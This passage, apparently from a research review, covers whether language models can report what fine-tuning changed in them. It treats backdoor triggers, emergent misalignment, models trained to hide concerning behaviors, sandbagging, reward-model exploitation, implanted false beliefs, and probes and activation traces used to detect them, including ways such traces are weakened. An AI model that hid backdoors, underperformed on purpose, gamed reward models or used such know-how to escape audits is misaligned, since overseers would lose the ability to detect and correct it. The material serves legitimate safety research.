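| Get the other player in a word game to say "ring" without saying it | Gemma 2 27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
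| The same, with "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | As above | 68% |

Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how often the original models gave these answers, but another of their tests gives a rough idea. When they gave a model the change it would have learned from insecure code and asked it about risk, 10% to 11% of its replies counted as risk-seeking. When they gave a model the change it would have learned from risk-seeking training and asked it about its code, about 20% of its replies described the code as insecure. The high rates in the table therefore seem to depend on training in the relevant behavior.

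Salience could more easily explain the results of the word game. A model that has learned to steer conversations toward rings might pick "ring" from any list. Asking which word it *doesn't* want the user to say would help test this. Slocum and colleagues asked about both true and false information for the same reason.

A model's self-descriptions can also change along with behavior that wasn't in its training examples. Training on narrow data, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make a model harmful in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, then tried to reverse it by training on correct answers. At each stage, they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative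 prompts and had the models rate themselves on scales such as one from harmless to harmful.

Training on wrong trivia answers raised the models' harmfulness from about 0.07 to 0.71 and their self-ratings from about 0.04 to 0.62, both on scales from 0 to 1. Subsequent training on the correct answers lowered harmfulness only to 0.43, but lowered self-ratings to 0.14. This reversed 83% of the change in how the models described themselves (0.48 / 0.58) but 44% of the change in how they behaved (0.28 / 0.64).

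The two smaller models accounted for most of this gap, since the largest model's harmfulness dropped to 0.18. The scoring may also have contributed, because the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. A model that was usually harmless could therefore score high on harmfulness and still describe itself fairly. Harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79 across all 15 models, but someone who relied on the self-ratings would still have thought the smaller models were nearly repaired.

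### Behaviors behind a trigger

Some models have a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks after a trigger and avoid them otherwise, then tested whether the models could report that they had a backdoor. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tried this with Gemma 3 12B and had much less success. On new gambles, the model chose correctly almost every time, with or without the trigger. But it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had a backdoor.

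Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, found a similar failure on a larger scale. They trained each model to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message opened with a certain code. One model, for example, brought basketball into its answer about language models if the code began with 432. When the researchers asked the models what topic they were trained on, without including the code, the answers scored an average of 1.21 on a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic. Asking 20 different questions raised the score only to 1.38. Putting the code in front of all 20 questions made the topic much easier to identify, because the models then brought it up.

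These results resemble those for implanted claims after training with the masked tag. In both cases, models had trouble reporting something that was largely inactive during the conversation. The more favorable backdoor results from Betley and colleagues show that models don't always have this trouble, and the failed attempt to repeat those results used only one model. But a risk-seeking model's accurate description of itself doesn't show that models can generally look up what they were trained on.

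### Facts that no training document states

An implanted claim appears in thousands of documents, often word for word. Models can also learn a fact by piecing it together from documents that never state it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney, without ever saying that the code name stood for Paris. They used five hidden cities and included only distances and directions to places at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city couldn't give the answer away.

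When asked which city a code name stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time. A model guessing at random among the five cities would be right 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between a typical food from the hidden city's country and foods from neighboring countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

The same approach worked to varying degrees for other kinds of facts. Models that saw only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition if it was as simple as x + 14, but had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition. In another task, models saw flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence, so a small group of documents was not enough to identify the coin. In 22 of 24 cases,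 the probabilities that the trained GPT-3.5 model gave to the two answers still showed which coin it had seen.

One control bears on whether models remember where such facts come from. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and didn't let the model reason in writing. This worked less well than fine-tuning on every task. They conclude that fine-tuned models probably learn the answer itself during training, rather than recalling the documents and working it out when asked. If so, a model could remember that City 50337 is Paris without any usable memory of the distances that led to it. It might likewise remember the 450°F figure but nothing about the articles that contained it.

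The code names also make these experiments a poor test of whether a model can tell where its knowledge came from. Since "City 50337" never appears as a city's name in ordinary text, a model could infer that anything it knows about the place came from fine-tuning. The task that best avoids this problem used no names. The model learned to apply one of two functions, chosen at random for each set of examples, and then had to say which functions it could compute in the task. It did better than the baseline but poorly overall.

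An earlier study tested the opposite direction, from description to behavior. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then gave the models a question addressed to Pangolin, in English and without mentioning German. The models almost never behaved as described when each description was repeated in the same wording throughout training. They often did when trained on 300 paraphrases of each description, and larger models did so more reliably. Later work similarly found that SDF works better with varied documents.

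When the descriptions came from two sources, Berglund and colleagues' models learned to favor the more reliable one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites related evidence that models learn more from sources that agree with the rest of their training data. A model can therefore take account of a source during training, but neither result shows that it could later name the source of a particular fact.

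### One direction behind the behavior and the self-description

When a model describes a behavior that nobody described to it, it might have noticed a pattern in its own choices. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning makes one broad change that affects both what the model does and how it describes itself.

Most of these studies use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a model's weights W unchanged and train a small addition to them. For an input x, a layer with an adapter computes

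h = Wx + (α/r) · B · A · x,

where α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is the number of independent directions in which the addition can point. At rank 1, A · x is a single number and B is a single column of numbers, so the addition is always some multiple of B. Whatever text the model reads, the adapter can only push its activations back and forth along one line.

Bozoukov and colleagues put a rank-1 adapter on one layer, and the share of replies that fitted the behavior was 100% for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the two word games. They then replaced the adapter with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the layer's activations. A vector trained for the purpose gave similar rates of 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%.

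A rank-1 adapter can use only a single direction. The results from Wang, Engels and colleagues are more informative because their adapters had rank 64 and could have used many. They recorded what an adapter added at different points in a training example and in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the tasks they compared, the additions lay almost along the same line. In a model trained to avoid risk, the words most closely associated with this line included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet".

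The proposed explanation is that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses those representations for many purposes. Fine-tuning on gambles would push the activations toward "risk", making the model choose riskier gambles and also making it more likely to answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The model wouldn't have to observe its choices or remember making them. For example, suppose the original model answers "risk" 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the push adds 3 to the natural logarithm of those odds, they rise to about 5 to 1, or 83% of the time.

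*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests a related explanation for the insecure code results. Pretraining text may already connect unsafe code with statements about writing dangerous code, so learning to produce one makes the other more likely.

A self-report that arises this way is still useful, since the behavior and the description have a common cause. But it becomes unreliable if something changes only one of them, as may have happened in the smaller GPT-4.1 models. It also isn't evidence that the model has a general ability to examine itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and that removing one from the other hardly affected the self-reports.

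The explanation is incomplete. Steering with a single vector can reproduce the self-reports, but this doesn't prove that every kind of fine-tuning works that way. Wang, Engels and colleagues got noticeably different vectors when they repeated the training from different random starting points. For the function 3x + 2, models with adapters on all layers had almost no ability to describe the function, while models with an adapter on a single early layer were often able to. The researchers think the larger adapter overfitted to its training examples. In the backdoor experiment, the single vector produced the behavior, but neither it nor the full adapter produced a useful self-report.

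If the explanation is broadly right, models should have little success recognizing implanted claims. A push toward baking at 450°F would make the model mention hot ovens more often, but it would not mark the figure as recently learned or false. The web documents in the SDF recipe may also prevent a constant push, just as they reduce salience. Nobody has tested this directly. An experimenter could measure what an SDF adapter adds on text about cakes and on unrelated text, with and without the masked tag, and check whether the model mentions the claim less often when the constant push is weaker.

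### Whether a model can predict itself better than another model can

Researchers use the term privileged access for knowledge that a model has about itself and that an outside observer couldn't get from the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced a test for it. They take two models, M1 and M2, and train both on thousands of facts about how M1 answers questions. Both then predict M1's behavior on new tasks. If they rely only on the training examples, M1 should have no consistent advantage. The measure is

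advantage = accuracy of M1 in predicting M1 − accuracy of M2 in predicting M1.

The researchers ask about a property of M1's answer, such as its second letter or whether it is an even number. If they asked for the whole answer, M1 could get it right by ignoring the request for a prediction and just answering the question inside it. The models have to respond immediately, without reasoning in writing.

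Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly in 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly in 49.4% of cases, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's in 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, by about 17 percentage points for Llama and 13 for GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability can't explain both advantages. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

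The advantage disappeared on some harder questions. Models trained to predict the length of their own replies, or the name of the main character in a story they would write, did no better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure from the user, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model can quickly simulate a one-word answer and identify a property of it, but can't do this for a long reply.

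Song and colleagues point out that M1 and M2 in this test come from different families. A model may predict its own answers well merely because similar models tend to answer alike. So they compared models with close relatives, including versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

They worked with pairs of sentences S₁ and S₂, one grammatical and one not. The direct measure of a model's preference is

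Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

which compares how likely the model considers each sentence as text. The second measure, Δmeta, is the model's preference when someone asks it which sentence is better English. If a model has privileged access, its Δmeta should match its own Δdirect more closely than it matches that of a near-identical relative. Across 21 open-weight models and 294 sentence pairs, the researchers found no such advantage. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. A second experiment on choosing the next word had the same outcome, including for sequences of random words, where no correct answer exists to make the models agree.

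The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues tested models without any training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before they had that training. It is still disputed whether trained models would have an advantage over a close relative. In one relevant experiment, Binder and colleagues took GPT-4o after its self-prediction training and changed its behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On new questions to which its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. The old and new versions are close relatives, so the result doesn't just reflect a difference between model families. A general push toward Claude's answers might have shifted the behavior and the predictions together, but the model still had to work out a property of each new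 answer.

In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to begin its answers with arbitrary labels and could then predict those labels without any training in self-prediction. The paper's explanation is that the model reuses its trained answer when asked about that answer. This is close to the shortcut that Binder and colleagues avoided by asking for a property of the answer, so the result is weak evidence for privileged access.

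*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) adds a stricter comparison, between a model's description of its own behavior and a prediction based on the average behavior of other models. On one of its tests, models described their behavior more accurately after fine-tuning, but the group average also predicted it better, because fine-tuning had made the models more typical. Suppose that models average 60 on a scale of risk-taking and that one model scores 40 but describes itself as a 60. If fine-tuning moves its behavior to 58 and it still says 60, its error falls from 20 points to 2 without any gain in self-knowledge. An improvement counts as self-knowledge only if it exceeds the improvement in the group average's predictions.

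Privileged access is also different from the ability to tell where a claim came from. Binder and colleagues exclude any fact that another model could infer from the training data. Someone who read a dataset full of risky gambles could infer that the resulting model takes risks, and someone who read 40,000 documents about 450°F cakes could infer where the figure came from. A model might therefore recognize an implanted claim without having privileged access. It might also fail to recognize one even if it can predict the second letter of its own answers.

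### Training models to report their own changes

Training can make models better at describing what fine-tuning changed. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to give particular weights to several attributes when making decisions. For example, a model choosing an apartment might give rent twice as much weight as floor space. The models could report the weights they had learned, and training them on accurate explanations improved their later reports, including those about decisions they hadn't learned through fine-tuning. Reports of several separate weights are harder to attribute to one broad direction, although a separate direction for each attribute might still produce them.

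Goel and colleagues fine-tuned thousands of copies of one model, each on a known topic, then trained a single adapter to make every copy name its topic. The adapter should also work on new copies. In the experiment with topics hidden behind a code, they trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. The adapter raised the average score from 1.21 to 4.76 out of 5, even though the questions didn't include the code. The score stayed above 4.5 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger.

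The second experiment comes closer to implanted claims. Each model was trained on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, such as one about a dragon boat race at a summer festival in Vancouver, but never saw the headline. With a newly trained adapter, the models summarized the event better than another language model working from their answers to 20 questions. Their summaries were also better than those produced by having the model write a news story and then summarize it. The adapter from each experiment was almost useless in the other.

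Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, addressed this weakness with larger models, more varied behaviors and an extra training stage that favored accurate reports over invented ones. Using larger models helped most. Among Qwen3 models, the rate of correct reports on new examples of familiar kinds of behavior rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

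They then tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviors and additional training not to confess them. Some acquired their behavior through SDF. An auditing agent with the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, which raises the rates for every tool. The adapter's lead was modest, but it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

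In two further cases, the adapter led models to describe parts of what they do, but not the trigger or purpose their trainers had in mind. Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models with a backdoor for harmful requests written in code. The models often reported that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the code. Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores replies during training. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such habits, compared with 2 without it, but never said that it was trying to get high scores. It had picked up one of the 16 by generalizing, without direct training.

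False reports are a problem too. With the adapter, two models known to deliberately underperform on tests reported something of this kind in 33% of replies, compared with about 16% for similar models that didn't underperform. One such report would therefore be weak evidence that a model is underperforming deliberately.

An adapter's success also doesn't mean that the model could have given the report without it. Before Goel and colleagues added their adapter, the models with hidden topics could barely name those topics. The weights contained enough information to identify the topic, but the models needed an adapter trained on thousands of labeled examples to name it.

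### What a model learned, and when

Some of these studies ask questions that mention training, but such questions test origin discrimination only if the model could give the wrong origin, for example by naming something it learned in pretraining.

| Study | What the model has to report | Does it test origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Bozoukov and colleagues | Whether it prefers risk, writes insecure code or wants a certain word | No. One question mentions fine-tuning, but only asks which way the training pushed the model. |
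| Vaugrante and colleagues | How harmful it is now | No. The researchers compare ratings over time, and no model has to recall an earlier stage. |
| Treutlein and colleagues | What a code name stands for | No. The code name itself suggests special training. |
| Binder and colleagues | How it would answer a question | No. |
| Goel and colleagues | What topic or headline it was trained on | In wording only. No model has an older topic that it should leave out. |
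| Shenoy and colleagues | Unusual behaviors | Partly. They compare new behaviors with older ones. |

Goel and colleagues asked models "What topic were you trained on?", but this may not test whether a model can report its training. They used the same question throughout each experiment, and the right answer was always the topic of the latest fine-tuning. An adapter could learn to name whatever topic the model now favors, regardless of the question's reference to training. Asking for the model's favorite topic might well have produced the same answers.

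*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the goal more precisely. It writes the fine-tuned weights as θ₀ + τ, where θ₀ is the original model and τ is the change. The adapter is meant to describe the behavioral change that τ represents. An adapter that described only that change would leave out anything already present in θ₀.

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an adapter helps a model report a behavior that the model had before the adapter was trained. They used two AuditBench behaviors, one of which was praising Anthropic researchers' work regardless of its quality. When the behaviors were added after the adapter's training, models with the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of replies. The rates were 8% and 10% when the behaviors were part of the starting model and the adapter had not been trained to report them. Without an adapter,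 the models reported neither behavior.

Models reported new behaviors more often than old ones (24% against 9%). If an auditor considered a behavior equally likely to be new or old, a correct report would favor "new" by only about 2.7 to 1. This ratio is rough because the comparison covers two behaviors and uses a different adapter in each condition. Still, the comparison shows that an adapter trained only on recent changes can make a model report older behavior too, so the report alone can't establish when the model learned something.

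A better test would teach two copies of a model the same two behaviors in opposite order. The first copy would learn to take risks and then to flatter the user, and the second would learn to flatter first. The experimenter would adjust the training until the two copies matched in how often they took risks and how often they flattered, then ask each which habit it had learned more recently. Copies that can only describe their current behavior would have no basis for answering differently from each other, whereas with origin discrimination the first should say flattery and the second risk-taking. The test would also work with two implanted claims, such as 450°F cakes and the Kansas vote, provided that the copies matched in how often they mentioned and accepted each claim.

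## What the model's internal activations show

A model that always answers 450°F may still contain information that marks the figure as false or recently learned. Researchers have looked for this information in the activations of fine-tuned models.

### How a truth probe works

As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list at every layer. To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run the model on each one, and record the activations h at a chosen layer on the last token. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b that make

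w · h + b

positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. Logistic regression, a common way to find the weights, also converts the sum into a probability of truth, 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, and the researchers found w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets a sum of 2, or a probability of 0.88, so the probe labels it true. A statement with activations (0.2, 0.9) gets a sum of −1, or a probability of 0.27, so the probe labels it false. The researchers can then apply the same weights to new statements, and neither fitting nor using the probe changes the model.

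Slocum and colleagues trained their standard truth probe on layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 statements unrelated to the implanted claims. Each statement was about which category something belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company. The researchers then paired each of their two-option questions with each answer in turn and applied the probe. They counted a question in favor of the implanted claim only if the probe labeled the implanted answer true and the reference answer false.

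For most implanted claims, though not the most egregious, the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. The documents had therefore changed how the model represented both statements.

Models that had the claim only in their prompt also scored high on this probe, and they can still recover the truth. The prompted Kansas model, for example, gave the amendment's real name after a warning. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model has lost its genuine knowledge.

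The format of the training statements may explain this. In the 200 questions, the correct answer was usually the one the model would have chosen. The probe may have learned to detect whether an answer matches the model's current preference, in which case it mostly repeats the result of the two-option test. Slocum and colleagues also tried the probe on ordinary chat replies, where the implanted claims scored lower. But the original model's score was already high in that format, so the probe probably didn't work well there.

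### A probe trained to catch implanted claims

The standard probe tests whether implanted claims look like ordinary truths. A stricter test is whether any linear probe, even one trained for that purpose, can separate implanted claims from ordinary truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 documents for each claim. They also included 20 subjects on which they implanted nothing.

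They trained this adversarial probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this with different subjects left out. If the training data included the cake claim, a probe with thousands of weights could memorize that 450°F is false. To detect the claim without having seen it, the probe has to use a cue that the claim shares with other false claims.

The probe caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. For the missed claims, the researchers found no linear difference from genuine knowledge that carried over from other subjects. A nonlinear probe or a probe on another layer might still find a difference.

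The 20 implanted true claims are an essential control. Each subject has a true statement and a false one, and the documents assert at most one of them:

| Subjects | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with an implanted false claim | Not in the documents | In the documents |
| 20 with an implanted true claim | In the documents | Not in the documents |
| 20 with nothing implanted | Not in the documents | Not in the documents |

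A probe that labeled every claim from the synthetic documents false would be correct for every subject in the first row. Without the second row, where those labels would all be wrong, a probe could succeed just by detecting whether a claim came from those documents.

When Slocum and colleagues left out the implanted true claims, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, although it still often classified two of them as true. It again classified all the claims about later events as true. SDF therefore leaves some trace of a claim's origin in the activations, but not enough for the probe to detect the most plausible claims.

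### What the probe relied on

To learn which cues the adversarial probe might be using, Slocum and colleagues fitted a similar probe to all 60 subjects. They compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many parts, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They examined the 20 features that matched the probe most closely. A positive score means the feature pushes the probe toward "true".

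| What the feature responds to | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False geography and history | Toronto is the capital of Canada | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported ideas | Nuclear bombs don't exist | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | A snail crawling around the moon | −0.26 |
| Things that are normal or typical | Ordinary data as opposed to outliers | 0.34 |
| Classification labels | "True" and "false" | 0.33 |
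| Cautious or traditional choices | Following established conventions | 0.31 |

The first two features are what we would expect if the model represented the implanted claims as false. The feature for hypotheticals suggests that the model may represent them partly as imagined scenarios, as it might if it were only acting as though they were true. But this is one of 20 features, and the researchers interpreted them by hand.

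The features for normality and caution more likely reflect the surprised tone of the documents. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detects this tone, and they caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claims. The implanted true claims may not fully control for tone, because the model that writes the documents is probably less likely to describe a true claim as surprising. Researchers could test this by rewriting the documents so that true and false claims sound equally surprising, then training and probing a new model. If the probe caught fewer false claims, it had been relying on tone.

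### Whether activations record when something was learned

If a model's activations show how recently it learned something, that could help distinguish implanted claims from its genuine knowledge. *Fresh in memory* tested for this signal in Llama 3.2 1B. The study gave 16,000 famous people random names, so that nothing the model learned in pretraining could help. It divided the names into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, using questions such as when a person was born. It then recorded the model's activations on a new kind of question, such as what a name means.

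The groups' average activations fell almost on a straight line, in order of training, when plotted in two suitably chosen dimensions. The lines from four separate training runs were roughly parallel. The researchers take this as a sign that the pretrained model already had a direction for recency, which would make the result more likely to extend beyond these invented names.

Linear probes could also tell when individual names had appeared in training. A probe trained to distinguish the first group from the last was correct more than 90% of the time on names it hadn't seen, against 50% for guessing. Groups that were closer together in training were harder to distinguish. Probes also worked on larger models, with about 85% accuracy on a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with a low-rank adapter.

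Several further experiments show what the direction tracks:

- Training on an earlier group again moved it to the most recent end, so the direction doesn't record when the model *first* saw a name.
- Training on one group for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further toward the recent end, so the amount of training matters too.
- After 30 more passes over all the groups mixed together, the probe could still tell the first group from the last about 63% of the time, although the model had now seen them all equally recently.

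The direction therefore isn't a simple date stamp. Neither the size of the activations nor the model's confidence explained most of the effect.

A model can be trained to use this information itself and report it. The researchers trained a model on two groups in succession, then fine-tuned it to answer which stage a name came from. On names left out of this fine-tuning, it was correct 79.8% of the time. The researchers don't claim that models use the information in ordinary operation, and they leave open whether a model could access it without such training.

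A more serious limitation for implanted claims is that the signal is tied mainly to names. In another experiment, every name appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes could identify the stage in which the model had seen a question only about 60% of the time, and not at all after mixed training. Most implanted claims are like these questions because they say something new about a familiar subject. Even if a model's activations showed that it had recently been trained on a lot of text about cakes, that would apply equally to "cakes bake at 350°F" and "cakes bake at 450°F". This may be partly why the adversarial probe missed some claims even when it could use their origin.

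### Traces in unrelated text

The subject of the fine-tuning can also show up in activations on text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same 10,000 web texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed

δ_j = h_j (fine-tuned) − h_j (original)

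at the middle layer and averaged it over all the texts. If fine-tuning had affected only text about cakes, this average should have contained little about them.

They interpreted the average in two main ways. They inserted it into a short prompt to see which words the model then predicted, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing. For a small Gemma model trained on the cake claim, the predicted words included "culinary" and the Korean word for "art". When they added the average to its activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method.

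The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had false claims implanted with SDF. An AI agent that received the activation results and could send each model five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Specific details were harder to recover, and the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

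Minder and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model overfit to the documents' shared subject, which is similar to the explanation for salience. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. All three models they tested then predicted the synthetic documents less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

This is evidence for the constant push that may also explain some of the self-reports of trained behaviors. Like the work on salience, it also supports mixing in unrelated text as a remedy. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, as in Slocum and colleagues' recipe, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. In the smallest Llama model, however, the web text also reduced acceptance of the claims.

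Slocum and colleagues tested the adversarial probe on a model trained without web text, which they left out to save computation. The documents covered 40 subjects, so the training was less narrow than usual. It may still have left clearer traces than training with web text would, so the probe might detect fewer implanted claims in models trained that way.

Even a strong trace of this kind reveals only the subject. An auditor could learn from it that the fine-tuning concerned baking, but not that 450°F is the implanted figure or that it is false. Computing δ also requires the original model, which the fine-tuned model can't access during a conversation.

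### Looking for words such as "false"

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief without training a probe on labeled truths and falsehoods. They used the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It works in three steps:

1. Take the activations h at a middle layer.
2. Multiply them by a matrix J that approximates how a change at this layer would affect the final layer.
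3. Convert the result into scores for every token in the vocabulary, using the model's own output step.

The highest-scoring tokens can include words that the model never writes. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten tokens were words for falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents. The table gives the average count for Qwen3-8B just after it read a claim in its prompt.

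| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | True | 0.007 |
| Original model | False | 0.534 |
| SDF model | False, and implanted in a different model | 0.324 |
| SDF model | False, and implanted in this model | 0.006 |

An SDF model still registers other false claims as false, but not the one it was trained on. For that claim, the count is about as low as the original model's count for true claims. The count for other false claims is about 40% lower than in the original model. This may be related to SDF models also becoming more credulous about invented things, but the general decline is too small to explain a count near zero for the implanted claim.

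A low count could also mean that fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that a lens fitted to the original model no longer worked. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same results. Their prompt-based models, which learned to accept any claim placed in a special tag, also showed almost no falsity words for tagged claims (0.013 for false ones and 0.010 for true ones).

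The readout is a less reliable measure of how firmly a model holds a particular claim. In the prompt-based model before reinforcement learning, the count had no clear relation to whether the model kept a claim after two rounds of objections (a rank correlation of 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the model kept claims with higher counts less often (−0.37).

Researchers could also check whether the model distinguishes claims by their origin. They could run the same test with words such as "training", "synthetic" and "recently", and compare implanted true claims with true claims learned in pretraining.

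### From a readable difference to a model that can tell

Even if a probe can separate implanted claims from genuine ones using a model's activations, the model itself may not be able to. Activations contain a great deal of information that may have no effect on the model's answers.

The probes depend on researchers' labels. The adversarial probe learned from statements on dozens of subjects, each already labeled true or false. The model that could name the training stage also learned from labeled examples. A model asked about cakes has no such labels, so it would need another way to learn which of its many internal differences indicates that a claim is false or recently learned.

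To show that a model uses a difference, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its answers change. If u is a vector of length 1 that points along the probe's direction, they can remove that direction with

h′ = h − (u · h) u.

The model that uses the inverse cube law but rejects it in the critique test would be a good one to test. If removing the adversarial probe's direction made the model stop rejecting the law, but removing other directions of similar importance didn't, the model was probably using that direction to recognize the law as false. Adding the direction would give weaker evidence, because adding enough of it can produce answers the model would never give by itself.

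Minder and colleagues' replacement experiment is a test of this kind. It shows that models use the trace of their training subject to predict more documents on that subject, which doesn't require treating any claim as suspect.

A model could also use signs of a claim's origin to tell that it was implanted. Slocum and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent model that knows about SDF could notice that a claim is associated with features of synthetic text and infer that it may be false. The documents' surprised tone would then be a clue to the claim's origin, even if the model had represented the claim as true until then. *Fresh in memory* raises the similar question of whether a model that found one implanted claim could use that claim's position on the recency direction to find others implanted with it.

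Even a model that could use such a signal might struggle to identify implanted claims without first narrowing down the candidates. Suppose the signal correctly classifies 90% of implanted claims and 90% of genuine ones, and that 1 of the 1,000 claims a model considers was implanted. The signal would probably flag that claim, but it would also flag about 100 genuine ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged claims would be implanted. If the model instead knew that exactly one of two claims was implanted, and that each was equally likely to be the one, then a signal that flagged only one of them would be right almost 99% of the time, provided that its errors were independent.

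A failed probe also doesn't show that the model can't tell implanted claims from its genuine knowledge. The adversarial probe tested one kind of pattern at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. A model can combine information across layers in nonlinear ways, and it can work out where a claim came from by reasoning, for example when the claim describes an event dated after its knowledge cutoff.
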